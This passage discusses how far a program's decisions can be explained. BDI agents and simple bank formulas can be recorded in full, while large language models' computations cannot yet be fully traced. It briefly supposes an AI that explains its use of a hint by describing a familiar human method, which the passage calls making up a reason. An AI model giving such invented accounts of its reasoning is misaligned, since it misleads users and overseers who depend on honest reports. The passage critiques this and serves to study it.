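The procedure suits some programs better than others. A BDI agent already stores the beliefs and goals it acts on, and a bank's formula is short enough to record in full. Nobody can yet make a complete record of a large language model's computation. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers could see only part of the computation behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and they needed a few hours to understand that part.

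A developer can record what a language model received, what it did, and how its answer changed when someone altered the question. An explanation based on that record could truthfully state that removing a hint changed the answer. But the record would not show how the model used the hint, so a program that explained this by describing a familiar human method would be making up a reason.
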